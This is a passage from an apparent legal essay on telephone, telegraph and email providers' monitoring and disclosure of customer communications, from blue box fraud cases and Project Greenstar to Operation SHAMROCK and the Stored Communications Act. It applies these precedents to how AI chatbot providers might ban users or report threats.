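One could object that jailing bookmakers for gambling would also reduce toll fraud, because they were among the most valuable customers for blue boxes. That may be true, but the argument would justify disclosing almost anything a suspected cheat said. A more serious weakness is that the judges did not need the footnote to decide the case. They had already excluded the tapes because the recording went on too long, so other courts could treat it as a non-binding comment.

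### Forty seconds of each call

A few weeks before Pacific Telephone attached its equipment to Bubis's line, Southern Bell began a more careful investigation in Miami. The Fifth Circuit set out the facts in *Kenneth Herbert Hanna and Nathan Modell, Appellants, v. United States of America* (1968). A telephone official in New York had noticed something unusual about a Miami number and told Gerard Doyle, Southern Bell's security manager, that the customer was probably using a blue box. Doyle found that the line belonged to Kenneth Hanna, whom he knew to be a bookmaker.

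On November 24, 1965, an engineer attached a detector to Hanna's line that counted 2,600-cycle tones. It had picked some up by that night, so Doyle had him add a tape recorder. The recorder started when it detected the tone and switched off after 35 to 45 seconds, with nobody listening. The equipment ran on and off for 23 of the next 26 days. In that time, someone on the line made more than 500 calls to a distant information operator. If the recorder caught all of them, it taped about five or six hours of sound, some of it just dialing.

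A federal grand jury in Philadelphia subpoenaed the tapes, which then went to the FBI. Even the first seconds of the calls revealed that Hanna was discussing bets with Nathan Modell, a man in New York. Agents used the tapes to get warrants, and found the blue box at Hanna's home and bookmaking materials at both men's homes. A court convicted Hanna of wire fraud and both men of gambling offenses, and sentenced each to six months in prison and five years' probation.

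Short recordings thus did little to keep evidence of gambling off the tapes. Southern Bell had recorded far less than Pacific Telephone, but a bookmaker's opening words can be enough to reveal his business. A limit on recording length reduces what a company learns about people whose secrets come up late in a conversation, but it does not control what the company does with the part it records.

The Fifth Circuit at first reversed the convictions. Judge Richard Rives rejected the government's argument that Hanna was a kind of trespasser whom section 605 did not protect. If that were so, he wrote, a telephone company could tap lines widely and then use the results whenever it happened to catch a cheat. He also pointed out that Modell, on the other end of the line, didn't know Hanna wasn't paying. Judge John Godbold agreed with the outcome on the narrower ground that the company had known about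 the blue box within a day or two but kept recording for nearly a month.

Judge Sarah Hughes dissented. She observed that when operators connected long-distance calls, they had to hear part of a call to charge for it. Automatic dialing removed the operator, which gave customers more privacy and the company less protection against theft. She thought the employees who guarded the new system should have the same legal position as the operators they had replaced.

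After a rehearing, all three Fifth Circuit judges upheld the convictions. The court now accepted AT&T's explanation that the company had legal duties to charge customers equally, keep records of its traffic and collect federal tax on each long-distance call. Letting Hanna call for free would have broken those duties, and the company had to record part of every illegal call to bill for it.

This reasoning weakens the limit in Bubis considerably. A company that records to prove a customer is cheating has to stop when it has proof, but one that records to bill for every stolen call can continue for as long as the customer goes on stealing. Southern Bell could have disconnected Hanna after the second day and would then have had no more illegal calls to bill for. The judges did not explain why it needed to keep the line open.

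On disclosure, the judges believed that a Supreme Court ruling about an unlicensed radio station obliged them to hold that section 605 did not protect someone whose use of the equipment was itself illegal. Hanna's use was illegal, so he had no protection, whether he was talking about bets or anything else. Modell had used his telephone legally, so the judges admitted the tapes against him for a different reason. They adopted Hughes's view that security officers help to transmit calls, which meant that Southern Bell could disclose the calls in answer to a subpoena.

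William Caming, an AT&T lawyer, telephoned the Justice Department on December 14, a week before the subpoena arrived. AT&T said he reported only that the company had found evidence of toll fraud in southern Florida and would disclose it under a proper subpoena. He gave no name, number or occupation. Rives had originally inferred that the company must have told the government more, but on rehearing he decided that the evidence didn't support the inference. But if a company can invite a subpoena, a rule against volunteering what customers say will rarely keep the information from prosecutors.

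No one in *Hanna* answered the Ninth Circuit's question of whether disclosing the bets would protect the telephone company. When the U.S. Supreme Court refused to review the case in *Hanna v. U.S.* (1969), Justice Abe Fortas, joined by Justice William Douglas, dissented and pointed to the conflict with *Bubis*. Fortas also doubted that the new wiretap act would permit what Southern Bell had done.

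### The property exception after 1968

Snyder had to apply the new act five years later. Himanshu Shah of Pittsburgh had allegedly used a blue box and toll-free numbers to call cities across the United States, as well as Japan, China and India. Bell Telephone began to suspect him in August 1973 because of computer printouts it regularly used to find uncharged calls.

John Harding, a security agent, then had the line monitored for seven days. By this time, the equipment could separately record the conversation and the digits that the blue box dialed. It also taped the first minute of each blue box call, which Harding testified was done to identify the caller. The company did not monitor incoming calls. One recording included the name Himanshu Shah.

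Snyder admitted the tapes. He found that Bell had enough information to suspect Shah before it recorded him, and that it recorded only what it needed to establish who was calling. He relied on both Bubis and Hanna. The difference between them did not matter here because the tapes contained no evidence of any crime except the fraud, and the search warrant covered only equipment connected with it. Snyder cited these facts as a reason why Fortas's doubts did not apply.

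The opinion does broaden the idea of protecting property in one respect, by including punishing the customer as well as stopping the loss. Snyder acknowledged that Bell had recorded the conversations solely to help the authorities prosecute Shah, and that it already knew enough to protect its billing. He nevertheless held that giving the tapes to the FBI protected the company's rights and property. This broader reading is reasonable if prosecutions discourage other people from stealing calls, since the prospect of a bill alone would deter few of them.

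The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, similarly says that companies may fight blue box fraud by intercepting portions of the calls that bypass their billing systems, but may not intercept, divulge or use communications for other purposes. It adds that one court had applied the exception to an airline that ran a computerized reservation system, and that Congress amended the exception in 1994 to cover electronic as well as wire communications.

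Unlike the service-observing proviso, the property half of the exception could therefore apply to typed conversations with a chatbot. It fits best when the user is stealing from the provider, for example by running up charges on someone else's account. If a user typed a threat against a landlord, the provider would have to argue that its own rights or property were also at risk. It might say that crimes planned with its product expose it to lawsuits. If a court accepted this argument, the narrow exception would become a broad one, because nearly any harmful conversation could lead to a lawsuit.

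### When the police want the company to listen

All these cases depended on the company acting for itself. The Fourth Amendment does not apply to a private company's search, and the provider exception does not let the police listen without a warrant. Harding contacted the FBI on September 4, 1973, while the investigation was under way. Snyder therefore noted that no agent had listened to the calls while Bell was recording them, and that Harding had run the investigation himself without any arrangement with the FBI.

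The same issue returned with cell phones in the 1990s. Thieves cloned phones by copying the identifying numbers of a paying customer's phone into another handset, so that the customer or the cellular company paid for their calls. In United States v. Pervaz (1997), a federal appeals court in Boston considered whether a cellular company that traced cloned phones had become an agent of the government. The judges declined to set a single test. They considered the government's role in starting or carrying out the search, how much control it had, and whether the company was mainly trying to help the police or to serve its own interests. The company had its own reason to stop the fraud, and the court found that it had not acted as the government's agent.

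In United States v. McLaren, decided the same year, a federal court in Florida read the wiretap act to require a substantial connection between the monitoring and the fraud under investigation. A phone company that finds a cloned phone therefore may not investigate everything its user may be doing.

In McClelland v. McGrath, a 1998 decision from Illinois, the police had asked a cellular company to listen to the calls of a kidnapper who was using a cloned phone and pass on anything that might help find him. The officers later argued that the company could have monitored the phone anyway because he was stealing its service. The judge did not accept this as a complete defense. The company's right to protect itself did not allow the police to direct the listening without a judge's approval, even though they had an urgent reason.

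The company's motive is hard to establish, however. A telephone company wants to stop fraud and keep good relations with the police, and an employee may have both in mind when he switches on a recorder. Courts can look for a request or an instruction from the police, but they will have more trouble with a company that has learned from experience what the police want to receive.

### Scanning millions of calls

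The rule that a company must suspect someone of fraud before recording their calls left open how it could come to suspect them. In Bubis, the company had counted the defendant's calls to information operators. In Hanna, the investigation began when an official in New York noticed something unusual about a line in Miami, and the judges did not ask how he had noticed it.

On February 2, 1975, the New York Times reported AT&T's admission that it had monitored millions of long-distance calls between 1965 and 1970 to stop people from cheating on tolls, according to the news digest *Sunday February 2, 1975* (1975). AT&T had kept the program, which it called Project Greenstar, secret until that year. Phil Lapsley, who wrote *Exploding the Phone*, a history of the people who hacked the telephone network, discussed the program in an interview published as *Their only crime was curiosity*.

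The interviewer dates Greenstar's start to 1962, three years before the start of the period AT&T gave in 1975. The company may have spent those years developing and testing the equipment. The interviewer also says that prosecutors used Greenstar's data in criminal cases while the program was still secret. Greenstar may have picked out Hanna's line, since the dates and the call from New York fit, but the Fifth Circuit's opinions do not mention the program.

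Lapsley learned about Greenstar from Amos Joel, head of switching at Bell Laboratories, who referred him to Caming and to Ken Hopper, a security specialist there. They told him that AT&T had wanted to know how common blue boxes were. If only 20 people knew how to use one, the company could accept the losses, but if the practice was widespread, it might have to spend a billion dollars rebuilding the network.

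Estimating how many callers were cheating was a sensible reason for AT&T to scan a large number of calls, and it required only a count, not the callers' identities. But the program also became a way to catch individuals. Once the equipment had found a particular line, it would have been strange for AT&T to ignore it, and by the interviewer's account the results did reach the courts.

Caming had concluded that Greenstar was legal. He and Hopper said the secrecy was practical, because blue box users who knew about the scanning would have evaded it and spoiled the statistics. That is a reasonable concern for any fraud detection system, but the secrecy also meant that for years no judge, regulator or customer could test Caming's opinion.

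His opinion was open to challenge. In Bubis, the Ninth Circuit based the company's right to monitor on the customer's suspicious behavior, but most of the people whose calls Greenstar scanned had done nothing suspicious. AT&T could have replied that a machine checking for a tone does not listen to anyone, and that monitoring began only when the machine detected the tone. That argument is stronger for the scan than for any recording that followed. After June 1968, AT&T also had to consider the service-observing proviso. The program ran for about two more years.

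*Wiretapping and Electronic Surveillance* (House Judiciary Committee, 1974) contains Caming's April 1974 testimony before a House subcommittee on wiretapping. He had been the lawyer chiefly responsible for security and privacy at AT&T since 1965, and so for almost the whole period of the monitoring. In his opening summary, he said that customers had a right to feel that a telephone call was as private as talking face to face. He explained how the company dealt with illegal wiretaps, court orders and national security requests. He also said that since 1967 its employees had found fewer than 21 wiretaps and bugs a month on Bell lines. He did not mention that AT&T had itself monitored millions of calls.

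He ended by assuring the subcommittee that the Bell System believed in telephone service "free from unlawful interception". He could say this sincerely because he thought Greenstar was lawful. Only members who already knew about the program could have realized that his assurance, limited to "unlawful" interception, did not cover it.

The House Judiciary Committee's *Surveillance* (1975) shows that the same subcommittee opened new hearings on surveillance on February 6, 1975, four days after the newspaper report. According to Lapsley, the program came out in Congress that year. It had ended about five years earlier.

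### AT&T's answer in 1966

AT&T had also told the U.S. Senate (1966), in answer to a question about service observing, that customers' conversations had never been recorded. This was false as a general statement about the Bell System, because two Bell companies had recorded customers' calls. Southern Bell had taped parts of Hanna's calls in November and December 1965, and Pacific Telephone had taped all of Bubis's calls from December 1965 to March 1966. The judge had convicted Bubis on August 15, 1966, a month before the subcommittee's hearing on the telephone companies.

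AT&T's headquarters must have known about this, because Caming had told the Justice Department about the evidence from southern Florida in December 1965, nine months before the hearing.

However, the statement may have been true as an answer to the subcommittee's question, which was about service observing. Security staff made the tapes in Miami and Los Angeles as part of fraud investigations, and neither case shows an observer recording a conversation between customers. The repair calls that the company recorded were between a customer and the company.

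AT&T therefore probably did not lie about its observers, but it left the senators with a mistaken idea of what happened on its lines. The senators wanted to know whether the company listened to its customers. AT&T divided its monitoring among departments under different names, so it could answer accurately about one and say nothing about the others. By 1978, its description had changed. *Captain Crunch's secrets, or beating the phone system*, a newspaper article from that year, reports that AT&T acknowledged taping part of a fraudulent call and said it recorded calls only in such cases.

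## The common carrier's duties to carry and to keep secret

Two legal duties limited how a telephone company could use what it learned about a customer. As a common carrier, it had to serve anyone who paid and followed its rules, so it could not cut people off because it disapproved of them. Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934 also forbade it to tell outsiders what it had carried. Neither duty stopped the company from listening, but together they left it few lawful uses for most of what it heard.

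### What section 605 forbade

The 1934 text first restricted the people who handle messages. *Sablowsky v. United States*, a case under that text, quotes its opening words, which covered anyone "receiving or assisting in receiving" a message or helping to transmit it. Such a person could not reveal the message's "existence, contents, substance, purport, effect, or meaning" except to recipients such as the addressee, other employees who forwarded the message, and the company's accountants. The company could also answer a subpoena or a "demand of other lawful authority". Because the ban covered a message's existence, an operator could not confirm to a stranger that a call had taken place.

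The other sentences dealt mainly with outsiders. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1939 that the ban on intercepting and divulging messages protected calls within one state as well as calls between states. Congress then changed the section in 1968, when it passed the wiretap act. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Unauthorized publication or use of communications* list the changes, which took only a few words:

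| Conduct | 1934 text | Text since 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a message one helps to carry | Banned for wire and radio | Banned for wire and radio, "except as authorized" by the wiretap act |
| Intercepting a message and disclosing it | Banned for any communication | Banned for radio |
| Receiving a message without being entitled to it, and using it for one's own benefit | Banned for wire and radio | Banned for radio |
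| Disclosing or using a message one knows somebody intercepted | Banned for any communication | Banned for radio |

The wiretap act took over the protection of telephone calls against interception, but it is less clear how the law treats an employee who hears a call lawfully and then profits from it. The Boston observers who allegedly bet on overheard racing tips may have broken the 1934 ban on using a message for one's own benefit, but that ban no longer covers telephone wires.

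The changes also affected the police. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. John Merrill Hall* (1973), a Tucson woman had heard suspicious conversations between car telephones on her household radio and reported them. State officers then listened for five weeks without a warrant. The majority held that section 605 no longer applied to the officers, because a Senate report described the new version as a rule for "communications personnel". A dissenting judge objected that the statute still contained the words "no person". On the majority's reading, section 605 now mostly binds the company and its staff, while the wiretap act governs the police.

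A willful violation can bring six months in prison, or more if the violator acted for commercial gain. Since 1984, the victim has also been able to sue, usually for at least $1,000 per violation.

### Customers the company suspects

In December 1939, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general and later Chief Justice of the United States, asked a telephone company to cut off Russell Brophy and Leonard Nevans. They ran a racing-news business in Los Angeles with a hundred trunk lines, and Warren said they were supplying bookmakers. The company gave the two men three days' notice. They sued to keep the lines, and Brophy swore they had no arrangements with bookmakers. They soon dropped the suit, but prosecutors charged Brophy with perjury and a jury convicted him.

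In *People v. Brophy* (1942), two of the three judges on the California Court of Appeal reversed Brophy's perjury conviction. A false statement is perjury only if it matters to the case, and they held that Brophy's dealings with bookmakers did not. The telephone company owed him service under its contract whether or not his callers went on to break the law, and the attorney general had no power to order otherwise. The judges wrote that carriers are "not the censors of public or private morals". Likewise, a railroad could not turn away a passenger because its staff believed he was traveling to a bookmaker.

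The judges added that if the customer's purpose did matter, the company would have to investigate everyone who applied for a telephone. This part of the opinion is the most relevant to monitoring, because a company that isn't allowed to act on its suspicions has less reason to look for evidence to support them.

The duty to serve had limits. The company's rules, approved by the state regulator, allowed it to disconnect a customer if the law prohibited his use of the line, though sending racing news was not itself a crime in California. In New York, *Shillitani v. Valentine* (1945) excused telephone companies from equipping an illegal business but required more than "mere suspicion or mere belief".

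California's regulator later made disconnection much easier. It ordered telephone companies to cut off any customer they had reasonable cause to believe was using a line to break the law, and it treated a letter from the police as sufficient cause. Edgar Sokol ran a club that legally telephoned racing predictions to its members. The San Francisco police chief wrote to Pacific Telephone about him in October 1961, and the company disconnected him two days later. The regulator restored his service after two weeks and then found too little evidence that he had broken the law, but by then he had lost his business.

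In *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966), the Supreme Court of California struck down the rule. The court required the police to show probable cause to an impartial tribunal before a disconnection, much as they would for a search warrant, and required that the customer get a prompt chance to answer afterwards. It declined to make the telephone company investigate the accusation itself, because that would give a private corporation the work of the police and the courts. The new procedure was evidently workable for the police. In a case before the California Public Utilities Commission (1969), they had obtained a magistrate's finding of probable cause against several customers' lines.

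### A decision from outside the company

Congress had adopted a gentler procedure for gambling lines in 1961. Under section 1084(d) of the federal criminal code (U.S. Code, 2011), a carrier must cut off a line if a law enforcement agency notifies it in writing that someone is using the line for illegal gambling information. The carrier must first give the customer reasonable notice, and the customer can go to court. Nobody can recover damages from the carrier for complying. A copy of the U.S. Code checked in July 2026 still contains the provision.

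*Telephone News System, Inc. v. Illinois Bell Telephone Co.* (N.D. Ill. 1963) concerned an Illinois company that played recorded racing information to anyone who called its number. On April 25, 1962, the Justice Department told Illinois Bell to disconnect the company and suggested giving it five days' notice. The company sued on May 4, the day before the cutoff, and the court kept the line open while it heard the case. Illinois Bell and the government then had to prove that the company was breaking the law, which they did. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 1964 without a full hearing.

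Illinois Bell did not need to listen to any calls, because the police brought the accusation and a judge decided whether it was true. The main weakness is that a customer who can't afford a lawyer within a few days loses the line based on the police accusation alone. Still, this procedure separates monitoring from action more completely than any of the rules on service observing. Section 1084(d) does not require a carrier to search its lines for gamblers, and the immunity covers only what the carrier does in response to a notice.

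### Free riders and abusive callers

The duty to treat customers equally could also give a company a reason to act against people who called for free. This was one reason the judges in *Hanna v. United States* accepted the recording of blue box calls.

Tariffs also allowed disconnection for harassment. Pacific Bell's rules, quoted by the California Public Utilities Commission (1990), let the company disconnect a customer who called someone with intent to annoy and used obscene language. In an earlier case before the California Public Utilities Commission (1977), a man twice swore at an operator at about three in the morning and ignored requests to stop. The company blocked his outgoing calls, but not incoming ones, for two hours the first time and four hours and forty minutes the second. The commission found that the tariff required the interruptions.

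These rules did not require monitoring, because someone on the other end of the line had heard the abuse and could complain. The operator was a party to the conversation and did not have to eavesdrop. The response was also much milder than closing an account.

### Records of calls

A telephone company also learns a good deal from records of whom a customer calls, when, for how long and from where. Section 222 of the Communications Act, which Congress added in 1996, restricts the use of these records. Without the customer's approval or a legal requirement, a carrier may use identifiable records only to provide the service that produced them or services that support it, to bill customers, and to protect itself or its users against fraud and abuse.

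This is close to a pure use restriction, because the carrier has to collect the records to connect and bill the calls. If the man with the lost deposit phoned three moving companies, his carrier could keep the numbers for his bill but could not sell the list to a furniture store without his approval. However, the exception for abuse is fairly broad, and customers may approve uses they have barely read about.

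The restriction did not protect location records. The large mobile carriers sold access to their customers' locations to intermediaries, who resold it. The carriers relied on contracts to ensure that customers had consented. A Missouri sheriff used one such service to track people without proper authority. Reporters exposed the practice, and the sheriff's tracking became public in 2018. About six years later, in April 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined the carriers nearly $200 million in total under section 222. The carriers contested the fines, partly by arguing that they were entitled to a jury.

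### Thirty years of telegrams

The secrecy duty failed far more seriously in Operation SHAMROCK. From August 1945 to May 1975, three telegraph companies gave military intelligence, and later the National Security Agency (NSA), copies of international telegrams. The Senate's Church Committee investigated the intelligence agencies, and its report *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* calls SHAMROCK probably the largest government interception program ever to affect Americans.

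Wartime censors had seen all international messages. As the war ended, Army officers visited the telegraph companies in New York and asked to keep copying foreign governments' telegrams. ITT refused. Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. The officers then returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to refuse. ITT gave in on the same condition, and RCA was willing once it had heard from the attorney general. The companies' own lawyers had all advised against taking part.

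According to the officers' report, the executives feared the courts and their employees' union, which had often reported minor breaches of the FCC's rules. The companies therefore kept the arrangement secret, and by March 1946 only two or three people at each company the Army mentioned knew about it. This kept the union, which may have been the best enforcer of section 605, from learning that there was anything to report.

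In 1947, Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution, at least under the current administration. The next year, his office tried to get Congress to relax section 605. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amendment, but not unanimously, and Forrestal's representative did not want a debate on the Senate floor. The amendment went no further, and the copying continued. The officials who had sought this change were probably not confident that existing law allowed the copying.

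The companies had agreed to help the government read foreign governments' messages. But RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic, including private citizens' telegrams, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign traffic. For years the NSA probably received too much paper to search by content. Then RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search RCA's telegrams electronically, including for names on a watch list of Americans. The list grew to include antiwar and civil rights activists. In the program's last two or three years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

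No company official could recall asking the NSA what it did with the telegrams, so the limit to foreign messages was only an assumption. In the House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights' *The Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (1976), Thomas Greenish of Western Union International testified that he learned in 1965 of a copying machine in the company's operating room, which as far as anyone knew had been there since the war. When he asked a government official for documentation, the official said he was taking the machine out. NSA documents date a similar discovery to 1968, and the company continued supplying telegrams to one country until 1972.

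In the House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights' *The Interception of Non-Verbal Communications by the FBI and NSA* (1976), ITT's president testified that his company's files also did not show who had represented it in the original agreement.

The NSA said the program ended because it had become less valuable and more likely to be exposed. The Church Committee concluded that taking Americans' telegrams without a warrant appeared to violate the Fourth Amendment. It was less certain about section 605. It thought that using telegrams for purposes other than foreign intelligence would violate the section, but found the 1968 wording unclear on whether using them for foreign intelligence would too. Because that uncertainty comes from the 1968 wording, it does not help the companies defend their conduct in the program's first 23 years.

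The government prosecuted no one. Seventeen people brought a class action against the telegraph companies, but such suits were hard to win. In Halkin v. Helms (1978), a federal appeals court let the government keep secret whether it had acquired the plaintiffs' messages, so they could not prove their claims. The larger consequence was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required a court order for much of the surveillance that officials had arranged through private assurances.

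### Whether an AI provider could be a carrier

Under current law, a chatbot company is almost certainly not a common carrier. The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information chosen by the user, between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. A chatbot is designed to return something different from what the user typed. The act defines an "information service" as a capability for, among other things, generating, storing and processing information. It imposes carrier duties only on telecommunications.

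In January 2025, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that even companies selling internet access provide an information service, and struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules for that reason. If the company that runs the cable to the man's house is not a carrier, it would be very hard to say that the company answering his questions is one. Section 222 doesn't apply to the chatbot company either. Whether Section 605 applies is less clear, because it binds any "person" who receives or transmits a message by wire, but a chatbot company would reply that it is the addressee.

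A legislature could create a new duty, and the best argument for one is that some people now depend on a chatbot for their work, much as Sokol depended on his telephone. The California judges protected him because losing it could destroy a lawful business and he had no real substitute. Chatbot users, however, can usually switch to a competitor. Chatbot conversations are also private, so a provider can't argue, as a social network can, that one user's posts drive away others.

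The strongest argument against the comparison to a common carrier is that a chatbot company takes part in the conversation. The railroad in *Brophy* carried its passenger to the bookmaker, whereas a chatbot might calculate the odds for him. A carrier can disclaim responsibility for its customers' plans because it adds nothing to them, which isn't true of a company whose product drafts the plan.

The First Amendment is another difficulty. A 2021 Texas law barred large social networks from removing posts because of their viewpoint. A federal appeals court upheld the law, with one judge relying partly on common carriage, but the U.S. Supreme Court set that ruling aside in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). The Court said that selecting and arranging posts for a feed is generally protected expression. AI companies could argue that deciding how a model answers is too. But in May 2025, a federal judge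 in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

The constitutional objection is weaker against a duty to provide an account than against a duty to answer every question. Under the first duty, the man could keep his account, but the company could still block the model from looking up his landlord's address. The law would take away only the company's power to exclude him, leaving it in control of what its product writes.

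The best-known recent proposal covers secrecy but not the duty to serve. In September 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that conversations with AI should be protected like conversations with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for serious misuse, such as threats to someone's life. Such a privilege would mainly keep conversations from courts and the government, and the company could still close the user's account.

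### What a duty to serve would do to account bans

AI companies now ban users under terms the companies write themselves. The users have little constitutional protection, because *Sokol* applied due process to a disconnection that the state had ordered. The Illinois court thought a telephone customer probably had a property right in the service, but it based this on the utility's duty to serve everyone. AI companies have no such duty, so a chatbot user has only the rights the contract gives.

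If the telephone rules applied, the company could not ban the man just because a classifier flagged him or a reviewer believed he meant harm. It could still exclude people who did not pay, used stolen accounts or attacked its systems, and probably those whose use of the service was itself a crime. For anything else, it would have to wait for the police or a court. It could respond to lesser abuse with something like the operator's two-hour interruption.

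A strict duty of secrecy would cause a serious problem if an AI provider also could not act until the police wrote to it. In the gambling cases, the police had their own evidence, and Warren's officers had watched racing information arrive at bookmakers' premises. When a man describes an attack only to a chatbot, the police have no such evidence, and if the provider may not tell them, they will have no grounds to write to it.

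A workable law would therefore need an exception, and the choice is between letting the company report a threat and letting it suspend the account. Suspension reveals less, but it may also do less for the landlord, since taking a chatbot away from his former tenant doesn't make him safer. The company would also have to suspend the account before any outside review, which the California judges refused to allow for bookmakers. But they also said that the process a person is due depends partly on the danger and on how quickly someone can correct a mistake. A threat of violence is more urgent than a bet, and a company can restore a chatbot account within minutes of losing an appeal.

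## Stored email, which providers may read but not freely disclose

Email companies may keep their customers' messages for years, so they have much more to read than a telephone company sampling live calls. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider read the messages it stores but restricts whom it may disclose them to. The Act is probably the closest thing American law has to rules for chatbots, though courts have not settled whether it covers them.

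### What a provider may read and whom it may tell

The two main provisions are in the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*. Section 2701 makes it a crime to access stored messages without authorization, with up to five years in prison for a first offense committed for commercial gain. Subsection (c)(1) exempts anything the provider authorizes, so a company that tells its staff to read a customer's mailbox does not violate Section 2701, whatever its reason.

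Unlike the provider exception in the Wiretap Act, section 2701 does not list permitted purposes. Other laws can still limit email providers, and customers have sued providers for scanning mail to sell advertising.

Section 2702 forbids a company that serves the public to "knowingly divulge" the contents of stored messages to anyone. The ban does not cover an employer that runs email only for its own staff. For customer records, such as names and login times, the section forbids disclosure only to the government.

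The protection also depends partly on the provider's own terms. A file in online storage is protected if the company holds it solely to store or process it and has no permission to look at it to provide other services. A storage company whose terms let it use customers' files for advertising could argue that the ban on disclosure does not apply to it. That would be perverse, because customers with weaker contracts would also have less protection under the statute.

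Four exceptions matter most here:

| Exception | Who may receive the message | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Service and property | Anyone | Disclosure is a necessary part of running the service or protecting the provider's rights or property |
| Apparent crime | A law enforcement agency | The provider obtained the message inadvertently |
| Emergency | A government body | The provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay |
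| Child sexual abuse | The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) | Disclosure accompanies a report under section 2258A |

These exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it. A provider may also disclose a message if the sender or recipient consents, and it will often argue that users consented by accepting its terms of service.

Suppose the man with the lost deposit had emailed a friend that his landlord would be sorry. If the email company believed in good faith that he was about to attack the landlord, it could tell the police, even if it turned out to be wrong. But the emergency exception covers disclosure only to a government body, so the company would need another exception to warn the landlord directly.

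### Crimes found "inadvertently"

The exception for apparent crimes is broader in one way, because the crime does not have to be violent or even serious. If an engineer repairing a damaged mailbox happened to see the man's remark about undeclared wages, the company could report it.

The exception is much harder to apply to a provider that scans every message for threats, because finding a threat is hardly inadvertent when the company built the scanner to find them. The company could reply that it was only enforcing its own rules and did not know in advance which customers were breaking the law. That reply is reasonable if it was looking for spam and found a fraud, but weak if the rule it was enforcing prohibits the same thing as the criminal law.

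The act's other exceptions are modest further evidence that deliberate scanning does not count as inadvertent. Congress wrote a separate permission for reporting child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, and until 2003 the act also separately let providers give the police messages that another law required them to report. Congress would have had less need for either exception if deliberate scanning counted as inadvertent. However, NCMEC is a nonprofit and not clearly a law enforcement agency, so reports to it probably needed their own exception anyway.

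On the natural reading, the exception covers what a reviewer finds inadvertently but not what the reviewer was looking for. If a reviewer opens the man's email to check for a threat and also reads about his wages, the company could report the tax evasion under this exception but would need a different one to report the threat. The Ninth Circuit's rule in *Bubis* was the reverse, since it let the telephone company report the fraud but not the bets. The exception thus permits the kind of disclosure that a use restriction normally prevents.

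### Microsoft reads a blogger's mailbox

In 2012, Microsoft suspected an employee of leaking its software to a blogger who used Hotmail, Microsoft's own email service. Investigators searched the blogger's account for correspondence with the employee. The Drum's *Microsoft changes privacy policy after Hotmail snooping controversy* (2014) identifies the employee as Alex Kibkalo and the software as Windows 8 code. The search became public in March 2014.

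Section 2701 left Microsoft free to open the mailbox. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Microsoft also disclosed what it found (EFF, 2014). The most likely legal basis for that disclosure is the property exception. The case still differs from the telephone companies' pursuit of blue boxes, because the blogger was not stealing email service. Microsoft accused him of a different wrong, and the evidence happened to be in a Microsoft mailbox. If he had used another company's email, Microsoft would have had to go to the police or a court.

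Microsoft initially defended the search in *Strengthening our policies for investigations* (2014), published on March 20. The company said that its terms of service allowed such a review and that it had conducted this one only because it had strong evidence that the third party meant to sell stolen code. It added that a legal team separate from the investigators had approved the search. A court had ordered the search of a home in the same investigation, but Microsoft argued that no court would have ruled on the mailbox because courts do not "issue orders authorizing someone to search themselves".

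That is true, but a judge could still have considered the matter. Microsoft could have taken its evidence to the police, who could have asked for a warrant.

Microsoft nevertheless promised stricter rules for future searches. It would search a customer's account only if a separate legal team within the company, and then a former federal judge from outside it, found enough evidence to justify a court order. A lawyer would supervise the search to keep it to the matter under investigation, and the company would publish the number of searches and of accounts affected. These rules were fairly demanding for an internal policy, but Microsoft would choose the former judge, and the customer would have no part in the process.

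The new rules lasted eight days. On March 28, after talking to EFF and other critics, Microsoft announced that if it learned someone was using its services to traffic in property stolen from the company, "we will not inspect a customer's private content ourselves". It would refer the case to law enforcement instead. Brad Smith, its general counsel, said the company would make this binding by writing it into its customer terms.

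The promise covered only intellectual or physical property stolen from Microsoft, so it did not apply to threats, child abuse material, spam or property stolen from anyone else. Techdirt's *Kudos* praised the company but favored a broader promise to keep everyone out of customers' content without a judge's warrant. Microsoft's promise did at least deal with the worst conflict of interest, in which the company is victim, investigator and keeper of the evidence.

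The promise remained in writing for at least ten years. A May 2024 copy of the privacy statement still included it as an exception to Microsoft's general right to open customers' content to protect its property. The July 2026 version, Microsoft (2026), keeps that right but drops the exception. It says only that if the company learns its services are being used to traffic in stolen property, it "may refer the matter to law enforcement".

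The sentence may have disappeared in a large rewrite on June 26, 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks companies' terms, counts 879 sentences removed and 211 added that day, though its summary concerns other changes. Microsoft said the rewrite made the statement easier to read. The current privacy statement allows Microsoft to open a customer's mailbox and contains no promise that it won't. The deletion does not prove that the company has started searching mailboxes for stolen code again, or that it has abandoned the promise elsewhere in its terms.

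### A duty to report without a duty to look

Section 2258A requires a provider that has actual knowledge of child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to NCMEC, which passes reports to the police. Since 2024, providers have also had to report the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. But under subsection (f), providers do not have to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for any of this.

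Many large companies scan anyway. *United States v. Johnson* (Pan, 2026), a federal appeals decision, describes how Google does it. A trained reviewer looks at an image or video and classifies it as abuse. Software then converts the file into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and stores the hash in a database. When a customer uploads a file, Google computes its hash and compares it with the database. If there is a match, Google sometimes has an employee look at the file and sometimes reports it without anyone looking.

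The law may discourage companies from looking for abuse, since a company that never looks will have little to report. But companies have other reasons to look, including the damage to their reputation if abusers gather on their services. Participation is uneven. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 reported anything in 2025, and five of them sent more than three quarters of the companies' reports, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

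### What AI companies report

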